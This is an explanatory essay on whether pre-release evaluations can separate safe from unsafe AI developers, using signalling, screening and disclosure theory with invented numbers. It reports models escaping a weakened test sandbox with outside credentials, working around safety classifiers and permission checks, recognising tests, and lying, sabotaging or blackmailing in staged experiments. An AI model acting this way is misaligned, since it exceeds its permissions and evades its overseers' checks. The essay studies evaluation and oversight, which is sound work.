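# Whether pre-release evaluations can separate safe from unsafe AI developers

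## What is hidden and what a test result can tell

A pre-release evaluation is a test that an AI developer runs on a model before offering it to users. The developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, run dozens of these tests on each major model and publish results when it goes on sale. Businesses can use the results to choose a supplier, and regulators can use them to judge whether a model or its maker needs restraint. Both want to know whether a developer is safe. Economists have studied similar problems since 1970, when George Akerlof described a used-car market in which sellers know the faults of their cars and buyers do not.

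### Who sees what

The developer knows far more than anyone else. It has the training data, snapshots of the model saved during training, logs of its employees' use and the results of every test it ran. A buyer has the price, the published documents and whatever it can learn by trying the product. A regulator has the same documents plus anything the law requires the developer to hand over. External evaluators see somewhat more than the buyer. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the non-profit METR and Frontier Design all tested the model underlying Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026.

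*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) starts from the claim that companies would invest the right amount in safety without further prompting if buyers knew the expected harm from each product and markets otherwise worked well. It explains that AI buyers are far from knowing this, because the systems are complex and people outside the developer struggle to get accurate information about them. Testing before release is appealing because waiting to count failures afterward would expose buyers and the public to those failures, some of which nobody could reverse.

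The buyer cannot observe hidden characteristics, which are facts that exist before the deal, or hidden actions, which the seller takes after it. *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) applies this distinction to organisations that adopt language models. A model's alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches what its developers and users intend, is a hidden characteristic because an organisation cannot observe it when choosing a model. The paper treats the model as the hired agent, but for the question of safe and unsafe developers it makes more sense to treat the developer as the seller and the model as the goods.

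If buyers cannot observe sellers' characteristics, they cannot reward the better sellers, who may leave the market (adverse selection). If they cannot observe sellers' actions, a seller may cut corners once it has the contract (moral hazard). *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) includes both problems in one model of a market for AI agents, with separate symbols for the quality and the action that a client cannot observe. A pre-release evaluation gives evidence about characteristics. A developer that passes in March can still switch off its misuse monitoring in June, so the buyer also needs its own monitoring or a contract that penalizes cutting corners.

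It also matters who runs the test. Economists call it screening when the buyer sets the test, and signalling when the seller produces the evidence and offers it. Kaltenpoth and Müller count benchmarks that an adopter runs on a candidate model as screening, and the developer's own documentation as a signal. By that standard, most pre-release evaluations are signals. Anthropic, for example, states in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it ran most of the evaluations in-house.

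### Three hidden facts

People who ask whether a developer is safe may be asking about its model's alignment, the care it takes, or the test results it has not disclosed. These differ mainly in how well the developer itself knows them.

An AI developer may not know whether its model is aligned, whereas Akerlof's seller knows whether the car is bad. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank CSIS, says that researchers have produced lying, sabotage and blackmail by models in staged experiments, and that they cannot fully explain why the behaviour emerges or confidently prevent it. Developers write similar things about their own products. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains the company's heavy use of containment during research by saying, "We cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm."

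Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows a developer relying on estimates rather than knowledge. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. It bases this conclusion on four claims about its evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, a review of how it trained the models in question, and its alignment tests. It words each of these claims more weakly than the conclusion, using "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four weaker claims can together support a stronger conclusion, but only to the extent that they don't share a mistake. Anthropic's estimate of overall alignment risk also changed quickly. The company rated the risk very low in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released on July 24. By September 1, when it released Fable 5.1 and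 Mythos 5.1, it had raised the rating to low, citing its own increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

The developer's care is a different sort of fact, covering how hard the company looks for faults, how well it secures its systems and whether it will delay a release that falls short. Much of this consists of actions, but the developer has already taken them by the time anyone buys, so at that point care is a characteristic like any other. The developer knows it reasonably well, while outsiders mostly have to rely on policy documents. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a safety framework, which is an organisation's policy for managing risk across all its frontier systems, from a safety case, which is a structured argument that one system is safe enough in one setting. OpenAI's published Frontier Governance Framework is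 a policy document, describing how the company assesses and mitigates risk under Californian and EU law.

Of the three facts, the developer knows only the unpublished results exactly. Anthropic explains in the Opus 5 card that it generally evaluates multiple snapshots during training, and that a "helpful-only" version without safeguards exists alongside the normal one. Unless the card specifies otherwise, its figures come from the final snapshot. Nobody should expect a company to publish everything, and the card already runs to more than 190 pages, but readers can't see what was left out, and selective publication can change how much evidence a published pass provides. A disclosure rule could force the developer to publish these results, but no rule can make it disclose the truth about a model's alignment if it doesn't know that truth itself.

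### Kinds of test, and the system card

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a benchmark of 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others had already published and checked how many the model could find again. It found 89.6%, against 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled, as Help Net Security reports. A high score is a selling point to a security team and a worry to a regulator, so there is no natural pass mark and someone has to set a threshold. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for instance, run from CB-1 (meaningful help for someone with basic technical training in making a known weapon) to CB-2 (a functional replacement for the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon). Crossing a threshold normally obliges the developer to add protections, but it does not make the developer unsafe.

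An alignment evaluation measures what a model tends to do, especially whether it acts against the intentions of its developers or users. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

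These percentages mean little without details of the set-up. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The two figures measure different things and do not conflict, but a buyer who saw only one would form a very different picture depending on which it was. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic concedes that this evaluation awareness makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

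Anthropic's broadest alignment test uses other models to do most of the work, which gives wide coverage with little human effort. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an investigator model puts the target through about 2,300 simulated sessions, based on roughly 1,150 handwritten scenarios, and a separate judge model scores the target's behaviour on about 30 dimensions. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the concern that the investigator, judge and target come largely from one model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It criticises only overconfidence in some verdicts and does not claim that the model was unsafe.

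Safeguard tests examine the protections around a model: its refusals, the classifiers that block dangerous requests, and the resistance of both to jailbreaks (inputs crafted to get past them). Before releasing GPT-6.2 in November 2026, OpenAI found that jailbreak resistance had got worse, and it adjusted the refusal boundaries of both versions for high-risk requests. The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's account in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and adds that the change only partly made up for the loss. More often, the published result is that testers did not find a problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, and the strength of that result depends on how thoroughly testers searched for one. Safeguard results also apply to a product rather than to its underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos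 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

Developers gather these results in the system card, which they publish with the model. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers seven areas: the catastrophic-risk thresholds of its Responsible Scaling Policy, cyber, safeguards and harmlessness, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment, model welfare, and general capabilities. A separate risk report, published on its own schedule, covers all the company's models together. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is instead organized around three categories of dangerous capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and the safeguards for each, with alignment tests under headings such as "Blocker Deception".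 Google splits the material for Gemini 4 Argon between a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report, by thezvi's count in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

This variety makes it harder to tell developers apart. The reported sandbox figures compare Claude models only with other Claude models. They are good evidence that Anthropic's newer models escape less often in that test, but they give no indication of whether a rival's model would do better or worse.

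### What one pass is worth

Tests are also sometimes wrong. According to thezvi, OpenAI's own biology tests showed little change between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. So a result can shift a reader's belief without settling the question, and simple arithmetic gives the size of the shift.

In this invented example, 30% of 1,000 developers are unsafe. Safe developers pass a test 95% of the time, and unsafe ones pass it 40% of the time, which is the test's false pass rate. Each developer takes the test once and honestly reports whether it passed.

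| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Unsafe | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| All | 785 | 215 | 1,000 |

Of the 785 developers that pass, 120 are unsafe. In the notation of Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.30\times 0.40}{0.30\times 0.40+0.70\times 0.95}=\frac{0.120}{0.785}\approx 0.15$$

One pass therefore lowers the probability that a developer is unsafe from 30% to about 15%, and a fail raises it to about 84% (180 of 215). The effect of a pass depends on the ratio between the two pass rates, not on how hard the test looks. If safe developers passed only half the time and unsafe ones 21% of the time, a pass would still leave the probability at about 15%. The calculation also assumes that the developer takes the test once and reports the result honestly. A pass is weaker evidence if the developer can retry or publish only its passes.

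Whether halving the probability is useful depends on the decision. A buyer who accepts at most a 20% chance of an unsafe supplier would refuse before the test and buy after a pass. A regulator with a 5% limit would refuse both times, and would approve after a pass only if the false pass rate fell from 40% to below 12%. For these two, a test separates safe developers from unsafe ones when the difference in results is large enough to change their decisions. Many tests could produce a real statistical difference without meeting that standard.

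### A safe model and a safe developer

Almost every evaluation in a system card tests a model, but the example treated the test as a direct measure of whether the developer is unsafe. A careful company can train a misaligned model without noticing, and a careless one can train an aligned model by luck.

Suppose that 30% of developers are careless, that careless developers produce a misaligned model half the time, and that careful ones do so 10% of the time. An alignment test passes 95% of aligned models and 30% of misaligned ones. (These numbers are invented too.) A pass lowers the chance that a given model is misaligned from 22% to about 8%, but it lowers the chance that the developer is careless only from 30% to 23%. Even a perfect test, which passed every aligned model and no misaligned one, would lower that chance only to 19%, because careless developers sometimes produce aligned models.

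This may not matter much for a single purchase of a fixed model. But a buyer who builds a business on one supplier will probably also get that supplier's next model, and a regulator has to deal with the company for years. Both have reason to care about the developer, and a model test gives only indirect evidence about the developer.

Inferring that a model is safe because its developer is careful is just as unreliable. Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must argue that the system is safe enough, and that evidence of a good process is not sufficient. In their view, even a developer that has followed its own framework exactly must still show why following it keeps risk acceptable. OpenAI reports that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. That is some evidence of care, though it comes from the company itself, and it doesn't establish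 whether the model OpenAI released afterwards is aligned.

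## Theory: when a test separates safe developers from unsafe ones

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how good used cars can disappear from the market when buyers can't judge the quality of each car. Buyers know only the average quality, so they offer an average price. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, which lowers the average quality of the cars still on sale. Buyers then offer less, and more owners withdraw.

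To apply this to AI with invented numbers, suppose a buyer would pay $10 million a year for a model from a safe developer and $2 million for one from an unsafe developer. If 30% of developers are unsafe and the buyer can't tell which, it will pay at most $7.6 million. A safe developer whose careful work brings its costs to $8 million can't sell at that price. Once the safe developers have left, buyers offer $2 million. The buyer and the safe developer together lose the $2 million they would have gained from a deal. Missed trades of this kind are a central result of the theory, according to lecture notes from MIT.

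A car owner can only sell or keep the car, but an AI developer can also spend less on safety and stay in business. Such cuts are probably the more realistic danger. A test that let buyers recognise safe developers would remove the pressure to make them, because those developers could then charge the full $10 million.

Even perfectly informed buyers would pay only for their own safety, though. In the economic model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), users pay less for a product they expect to harm them, but the harm they expect it to do to others doesn't affect its price. If the worry is that strangers will use an AI model to attack a hospital, a regulator has to act on the test results, because that risk won't lower the AI model's price.

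### What makes a signal credible

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) examines when a buyer can trust evidence that the seller chose to produce. In his example, less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Each unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting 1.5 units then raises a worker's pay by 1, but it costs a less productive worker 1.5 and a more productive worker only 0.75. Only the more productive workers gain from getting the education, so employers can use it to tell the two groups apart even if it teaches the workers nothing.

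Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has this effect. Below 1, everyone gets the education and employers learn nothing from it. So a signal separates the types only if the bad type would lose more than it gains by sending it, while the good type would still benefit.

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applies signalling theory to how AI developers convey that their technology and methods are good for society. Rosenstock argues that stated ethical commitments cannot do this on their own, because they would have to correlate reliably with ethical behaviour. An unsafe developer can publish a list of principles as easily as a safe one. Rosenstock therefore asks how hard a signal is to fake and how much a developer must give up to send it, and warns that a signal requiring a large sacrifice may be incompatible with competitive success. For example, a developer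 that delayed every model for a year to prove its caution might lose most of its customers.

### Charging for attempts

The invented test from the previous section passes 95% of safe developers and 40% of unsafe ones. Suppose that a reputation for safety is worth 100 to any developer, that buyers give this reputation to anyone who passes, and that each attempt costs a fee $F$. A safe developer expects to gain $95-F$ from an attempt and an unsafe one expects $40-F$. Only safe developers will take the test if

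$$0.40\times 100 < F < 0.95\times 100$$

With a fee of 60, a safe developer expects to gain 35, while an unsafe one expects to lose 20 and so does not take the test. This meets Spence's condition even though everyone pays the same fee, because an unsafe developer needs more attempts to pass. A pass costs it 150 on average, compared with about 63 for a safe developer.

If attempts are free, an unsafe developer has a 78% chance of passing at least once in three attempts and a 99% chance in ten. Every developer eventually passes, so a pass leaves the probability that a developer is unsafe at the original 30%. A small fee doesn't help. With a fee of 30 per attempt, an unsafe developer still expects to make 10 on each one, so it keeps trying until it passes.

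These figures assume that each attempt's result is independent of the others. Rerunning the same test on the same model might give the same result every time, but a developer can try another snapshot, prompt or setting. It can also fix the fault before retrying, which a regulator would want, but the fee discourages this too.

If only safe developers pay the fee, a buyer who sees a developer pay should conclude that it is safe, even if it then fails the test. But if buyers acted on that conclusion, an unsafe developer could pay 60 for a reputation worth 100, and the test would no longer separate safe developers from unsafe ones. Buyers therefore have to reward only developers that pass, even though they know this is unfair to the 5% of safe developers that fail.

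The fee must also exceed 40% of the value of a reputation for safety. For a developer with billions of dollars in sales, that is probably more than the test costs to run, so someone would have to charge the higher fee deliberately. No single fee suits every developer, either. Suppose the reputation is worth 300 to a large company and 50 to a start-up, and the fee is 60. The large company would pay it even if unsafe, because it expects to gain 120, while the start-up would refuse even if safe, because it expects only 47.5. A test with a false pass rate of 5% would solve much of this problem. The large company would then expect only 15 if unsafe, and with a fee of 30, each company would take the test only if it was safe.

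*Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020) extends Spence's model to employers who have some direct but imperfect information about workers. Some good workers then skip the education, and the better-informed employers hire them anyway. A safe AI developer with expert customers might skip a costly public test for the same reason, so the lack of a pass would be weaker evidence that a developer is unsafe than in Spence's original model.

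### Paying for harm later

A penalty can separate safe developers from unsafe ones, as a fee can. The Wikipedia article *Signalling (economics)* includes penalties among the costs that can support separation. Suppose the test is free, so any developer can eventually pass, but one that passes and later causes serious harm must pay a penalty. Unsafe developers cause such harm half the time and safe ones 2% of the time. If the penalty is above 200, the reputation is not worth the risk to an unsafe developer, while a safe developer would accept the risk of a penalty of up to 5,000. The range is so wide because the two types differ much more in how often they cause harm than in how often they pass the test.

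A regulator can also combine a fee with a penalty. If each attempt costs 20, a penalty just above 100 is enough to deter an unsafe developer. After allowing for the penalty, a pass would be worth slightly under 50 to that developer, so a 40% chance of passing would be worth less than the fee.

Penalties can be difficult to collect. A company that can lose at most 150 treats a penalty of 2,000 as a penalty of 150. Its expected cost is 75, so an unsafe company would still seek the reputation. Guerreiro and colleagues add that harm may be hard to measure and to link to a specific model. If the regulator could prove only half the cases, it would have to double the minimum penalty to 400. A fee avoids these problems because the developer pays before anything goes wrong.

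### Letting developers choose their terms

A regulator can also learn from the terms a developer picks. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz worked out this kind of screening for insurance in 1976. An insurer cannot see which drivers are careful, but it can find out by offering full cover at a high price and partial cover at a low one. Drivers who expect accidents buy full cover, and careful drivers take the cheaper policy because they rarely need the extra cover.

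The careful drivers lose out under this arrangement because the insurer can't offer them full cover at a price that reflects their low risk without also attracting the careless drivers. The arrangement can also fail when there are few careless drivers, since a rival insurer could then attract everyone with a single policy. A lone regulator has no such rival, although a developer may be able to move to another country.

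In *The Economics of Regulating AI* (2026), the Harvard economist Roland Fryer also starts from the problem that a regulator often cannot observe a company's true costs, motives or daily behaviour, and that the company knows this and acts strategically. He reports that companies he works with have dropped hiring algorithms that produced more meritocratic results than human judgment, because the legal risk outweighed the benefit. He proposes using mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with rules that make it in people's interest to reveal what they know. Companies would choose from a menu of regulatory tracks instead of all facing the same duties.

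In a two-track version, a company chooses between an audit track, where it gives a certified auditor full access in return for lighter duties, and a liability track, where it keeps its secrets but pays for any harm it causes, whether or not it was negligent. The hope is that a company with something to hide will avoid the audit track.

Fryer's short newspaper article does not include the arithmetic needed to test that hope. Suppose the auditor fails 60% of unsafe companies and 5% of safe ones, a failed audit costs 150, and the lighter duties cost 5. The audit track then costs an unsafe company 95 on average and a safe one 12.5. On the liability track, suppose a harmful event costs 100 in damages and happens as often as in the penalty example. The expected cost is 50 for an unsafe company and only 2 for a safe one, because safe companies rarely cause harm. Both therefore choose liability,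 and the regulator learns nothing from their choices.

Adding a fixed charge of 20 to the liability track repairs the menu:

| Expected cost | Audit track | Liability track with charge |
|---|---|---|
| Safe company | 12.5 | 22 |
| Unsafe company | 95 | 70 |

Safe companies now choose the audit and unsafe ones choose liability. The charge has to be between 10.5 and 45, so the regulator needs to know roughly how accurate the audits are and how often each type of company causes harm. The menu identifies unsafe companies but doesn't stop them from selling their products, and they pay for the damage only if they can.

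### Training to the test

The pass rates in these calculations are fixed, but a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. Suppose unsafe developers raise their pass rate from 40% to 90% this way without becoming safer. A pass then lowers the probability that a developer is unsafe only from 30% to 29%. A fee could still separate the types, but it would have to fall between 90 and 95. No regulator knows the value of a reputation that precisely, so in practice safe and unsafe developers would pool.

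The obvious response is to keep the questions secret, and *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, works out when this helps. In their setup, the evaluator wants a model to do well on every task that matters to society but knows only some of those tasks. They prove that if the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, no scoring rule can guarantee the best outcome. The developer has no reason to train for anything outside the set, which could include fixing a safety problem the evaluator hasn't thought of.

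In their alternative, the evaluator keeps its set private, draws one task at random and scores the model on that. A developer that doesn't know what is in the set will train for whatever it thinks might come up. If it overestimates the evaluator, it may even train for tasks that the evaluator has never heard of. Truong and colleagues show that society's loss, compared with the best model the developer could have built, satisfies

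$$\text{loss}\le 4B\times \text{TV}(\mu,\tilde\pi)$$

Here $\mu$ is how much each task matters to society, and $\tilde\pi$ is the developer's belief about how likely each task is to come up. TV is the total variation distance between them, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't overlap. $B$ is the largest possible gap between two models' scores on any one task.

So the method works perfectly when the developer expects the evaluator to test what matters. For other developers, the guarantee is weaker than it looks. The loss can never exceed $B$, so the formula is informative only when the distance is below a quarter. A developer that expects only chemistry questions in English will train for those, even if the evaluator keeps its questions private.

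Secrecy also wears out. A score based on one task is very noisy, so an evaluator will want to use several, and the developer sees which tasks came up. Truong and colleagues consider a developer that knows every possible task and begins with accurate beliefs about what matters. After $t$ rounds with $k$ tasks each, out of $|F|$ possible tasks, their bound on the loss is

$$4B\times\frac{kt}{kt+|F|}$$

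With 400 possible tasks, this bound stops being informative once the developer has seen about 133 of them. Reaching that point takes about 33 rounds with four tasks per round, but just over four rounds with 32 tasks per round.

The evaluator can counter the leak by finding gaps in its tests, for instance through reports of failures in use, and shifting its questions towards them. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The evaluator could use only 90 of the tasks, which covered four of the eight underlying skills. When it never corrected its questions, the loss grew each round, and grew faster if it revealed more tasks. When it shifted 10% or 20% of its weight towards a gap each round, the loss peaked and then fell. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely updated its questions, which Truong and colleagues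 consider the default for many benchmarks.

Their theoretical model has a single developer and concerns the breadth of its AI system's abilities, so it doesn't prove that private tests separate safe developers from unsafe ones. It does give a reason to expect that private, changing tests would keep the false pass rate from gradually rising. However, private tests are harder for outsiders to check.

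### Developers who do not know their own type

Fees and menus work by getting developers to act on what they know about themselves. The assumption that they have this knowledge is a strong one for alignment, since a developer may not know whether its own model is aligned.

Suppose no developer knows its type, and each knows only that 30% are unsafe. Each then estimates a 78.5% chance of passing the original test, so all of them pay the fee of 60. A developer that fails should now estimate an 84% chance that it is unsafe and only a 49% chance of passing next time, so it won't pay 60 to try again. The fee no longer deters unsafe developers from taking the test, but it still deters them from retrying. A pass therefore lowers the probability that a developer is unsafe from 30% to about 15%, as in the one-attempt example. Lowering it further would require a more accurate test.

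The two-track menu does worse. A company that puts its own chance of being unsafe at 30% expects to pay about 37 on the audit track and 36 on the liability track, so it chooses liability. Every other company makes the same choice, and the regulator therefore learns nothing from it.

Developers do know more about their own care. In the previous section's example, the careful developer's models are misaligned 10% of the time and the careless developer's 50%. Suppose 95% of aligned models and 40% of misaligned ones pass the test. The careful developer then has an 89.5% chance of passing and the careless one 67.5%. A fee of 80 attracts only careful developers, and fewer than 5% of the models that pass are misaligned. So a fee could separate developers by care even when nobody knows which models are aligned.

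This requires careless developers to realise that they are careless, and many presumably don't. Overconfidence is harder to deal with than ignorance, because an unsafe developer that is certain it is safe expects to pass 95% of the time. It pays the fee, blames failure on bad luck and pays again. Its actual chance of passing is 40% per attempt, so it will eventually pass. A regulator facing such developers would have to limit the number of attempts as well as charge for them.

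### When developers and regulators disagree about the harm

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, neither the developer nor the regulator knows how harmful a product is. The developer is sincerely more optimistic, and the regulator cannot observe how much more. They can learn about the harm through a beta test, which in this model means releasing the product to a limited number of users and observing the effects.

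A simplified example with invented numbers shows why taxes fail here. Each user gains $10 from a product, and the developer charges that amount. The product does either no harm to other people or $120 of harm per user. The regulator considers the two equally likely, while the developer puts the chance of harm at 5%. The regulator therefore expects immediate release to cost society $50 per user, after subtracting the $10 benefit.

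If the regulator taxes harm after it occurs, the developer expects to pay only $6 per user and releases the product to everyone. The same tax would have worked on a developer that shared the regulator's beliefs.

The regulator could instead charge its own estimate of the harm, $60 per user, in advance. Full release would then be unprofitable, but the developer might still sell to a limited group at a loss to learn more. The developer expects good news 95% of the time, while the regulator expects it half the time, so the developer overvalues the test and exposes too many people. The regulator could correct for this by taxing optimists more, but it would need to know who they are. If it asks, developers will pretend to be pessimists to lower their tax. If it sets a single rate, most developers will run tests of the wrong size.

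The two-stage rule sets the number of users directly. In the first stage, the regulator permits full release if the expected benefit covers the expected harm. Otherwise it limits the developer to a test on $\mu_1$ users:

$$\mu_1=\kappa\times\min\left\{\left(\frac{\alpha\Lambda N}{\kappa}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}},\,1\right\}$$

There are $N$ potential users. A test on $\kappa$ users is certain to be informative, and a smaller test on $\mu_1$ users has a $(\mu_1/\kappa)^\alpha$ chance of being so, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. $\Lambda$ compares the future gain from learning, per potential user, with the expected loss from each test user. In the second stage, the regulator weighs benefit against harm again, using whatever the test has revealed, and either approves the product or orders its withdrawal.

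In the example, learning the truth is worth $5 per potential user (half of $10) because it lets society keep a harmless product. Each test user costs $50. If the two periods count equally, $\Lambda$ is 0.1. With a million potential users, $\kappa$ at 100,000 and $\alpha$ at one half, the regulator should allow 25,000 test users, which gives an even chance of learning the truth. The optimistic developer paying the $60 tax would have chosen about 90,000.

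The regulator does not need to know the developer's beliefs, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator. Each therefore wants to sell at least as many copies as the limit allows, sells exactly that number, and gains nothing by feigning pessimism. The rule also works when a developer cannot pay for all the damage it might cause, whereas taxes on realised harm fail in that case even if everyone agrees about the risks.

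The result is only as good as the regulator's estimates, because Guerreiro and colleagues define the best outcome by the regulator's beliefs. It also requires that the regulator be able to reverse the release. If users can download a model and keep it, there is no second stage, and the regulator has to permit or forbid the release based on what it already knows.

Guerreiro and colleagues' test produces information that neither side had before, and they state that it does not screen types of developer. A regulator following this rule could block a harmful product without ever finding out whether its developer was careless or unlucky, so the approach is attractive when developers don't know their own type. But everyone in the model sees the test results, whereas AI developers run most of the tests on their models themselves and choose which results to publish.

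## Theory: what follows when developers choose which results to publish

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that hiding bad results can be useless, because buyers may take silence as bad news. This argument, called unravelling, relies on strict conditions. Most of them probably don't hold for AI developers, so a developer may still be able to look safe by hiding its bad results.

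### How silence gives a bad result away

Suppose each developer runs one safety test that gives an exact score from 0 to 1, with every score equally likely. Buyers pay a price equal to the score they expect a developer to have. A developer can publish its score or say nothing, but it can't publish a false one.

If every developer published nothing, buyers would pay the average, 0.5. Any developer with a score above 0.5 would earn more by publishing. Once those developers have published, the silent ones have scores between 0 and 0.5, so buyers pay them only 0.25. Developers with scores between 0.25 and 0.5 now publish too, and buyers pay the remaining silent developers 0.125. This continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain from publishing. Buyers who can follow this reasoning can assume from the start that any silent developer has a score of 0.

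Buyers would therefore learn every score without any law requiring publication. This only happens if publishing is free and buyers know that each developer has a score. Buyers must also notice when a score is missing and ask why, which a customer skimming a 190-page system card may not do.

Everyone must also agree on which scores are good. They disagree about hacking tests, so a developer that doesn't publish its score might be hiding a low one from buyers or a high one from regulators. Silence about alignment tests is easier to interpret because almost every reader wants the same result.

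### When buyers don't know whether a result exists

Ronald Dye (1985) and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon (1988) dropped the assumption that buyers know a score exists. Suppose each developer has a score with probability $q$, and those without one can't prove it. A developer with a bad score can then pass for one that never ran the test.

Let $x$ be the score below which developers stay silent. The silent group then has two parts. A fraction $1-q$ of all developers have no score, and their average quality is 1/2. A fraction $qx$ have a score below $x$, and their average is $x/2$. A developer that scores exactly $x$ must earn the same whether it publishes or not, so $x$ has to equal the price of silence:

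$$x=\frac{(1-q)\cdot\frac12+qx\cdot\frac{x}{2}}{(1-q)+qx}$$

which rearranges to

$$\frac{q x^2}{2}+(1-q)x=\frac{1-q}{2}$$

If half of developers have a score, those who score below 0.41 don't publish it. The cut-off falls to 0.24 if 90% have a score, and to 0.09 if 99% do. So even a little doubt about whether a developer has a result lets quite a few developers hide low scores.

This lowers the price for developers that really have no score. At $q=0.9$, about 68% of silent developers are hiding a score. The rest have an average quality of 0.5, but buyers can't tell the two groups apart, so they pay both 0.24. *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020) describes the same difficulty where sellers must pay a tester. A seller that doesn't buy the test can't prove that it didn't, so buyers allow for the possibility that it got a low score and hid it.

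AI buyers are in a similar position. If a system card gives no result for a particular sabotage test, they usually can't tell whether the developer skipped the test or withheld a result it disliked. A public register of the tests each developer has run, even without scores, would remove this doubt. Buyers could then assume the worst about any registered test with no published score.

### When publishing is costly

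Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a cost of publishing can also stop unravelling. Suppose buyers know that every developer has a score, but publishing it costs 0.1. Developers then stay silent if they score below 0.2, which is twice the cost of publishing. Buyers pay a silent developer 0.1, whereas a developer that scores 0.15 would net only 0.05 by publishing.

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, give a formula that combines this cost with doubt about whether a score exists. Applied to the example, it gives these cut-offs:

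| Developers with a score | Publishing is free | Publishing costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| 90% | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.20 |

Publishing a result might expose an AI developer to a lawsuit, give competitors a hint about its methods, or help someone trying to build a weapon. Outsiders rarely know how large these harms are. Bertomeu and colleagues show that when outsiders don't know how harmful publishing would be, Dye's result follows as a special case. If half of developers can publish without harm and the other half have results too hazardous to publish at all, the cut-off is again 0.41. A developer whose result is merely embarrassing can claim that it is hazardous. The calculation assumes that hazard and quality are unrelated. If worse models are more likely to have hazardous results, buyers should pay less for models whose developers publish nothing, and more of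 the developers that can publish will do so.

Costs don't always lead developers to hide their results, though, and Bertomeu and colleagues call it a common mistake to think they do. If each developer loses 30% of its score by publishing, everyone except the very worst still publishes, because the average score of the silent group is always too low to make silence worthwhile. At 60%, it becomes possible for every developer to stay silent, because even one with a perfect score would net only 0.4 by publishing, compared with 0.5 by staying silent. This version has the same mathematics as Akerlof's used-car market, with publishing corresponding to keeping the car. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) finds that full disclosure is also possible with a positive cost when readers process information imperfectly, and that it is possible at higher costs as their errors grow.

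Developers can also hide the age of a result by staying silent about it. In *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), owners of exact but ageing information can pay to certify how fresh it is. They pay when it is fresh and say nothing when it is sufficiently stale. An AI developer that has changed its model since the last test has a similar reason to be vague about dates.

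### When buyers don't know how many tests a developer ran

So far each developer has had at most one result, but in practice it can test repeatedly and publish the best outcome. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates an AI market in which a developer's published score on a benchmark is its highest to date. The paper also cites research documenting leaderboard manipulation.

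In the running example, where unsafe developers pass 40% of the time, one pass from a single attempt lowers the probability that a developer is unsafe from 30% to about 15%. If the developer can make $N$ independent attempts and publish one pass, an unsafe developer gets at least one pass with probability $1-0.6^N$. A reader who sees a published pass and knows the number of attempts should then assign a 22% probability that the developer is unsafe if there were two attempts, and 28% if there were five. With ten attempts, almost every developer passes at least once, so the probability is back to about 30%.

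Now suppose the developer has to show all ten results, and buyers require at least eight passes. An unsafe developer manages this 1.2% of the time and a safe one 98.8% of the time:

$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{at least 8 of 10})=\frac{0.30\times0.0123}{0.30\times0.0123+0.70\times0.988}\approx0.005$$

The developer ran the same ten tests in both cases, so the drop in probability from about 30% to about 0.5% comes entirely from the reporting.

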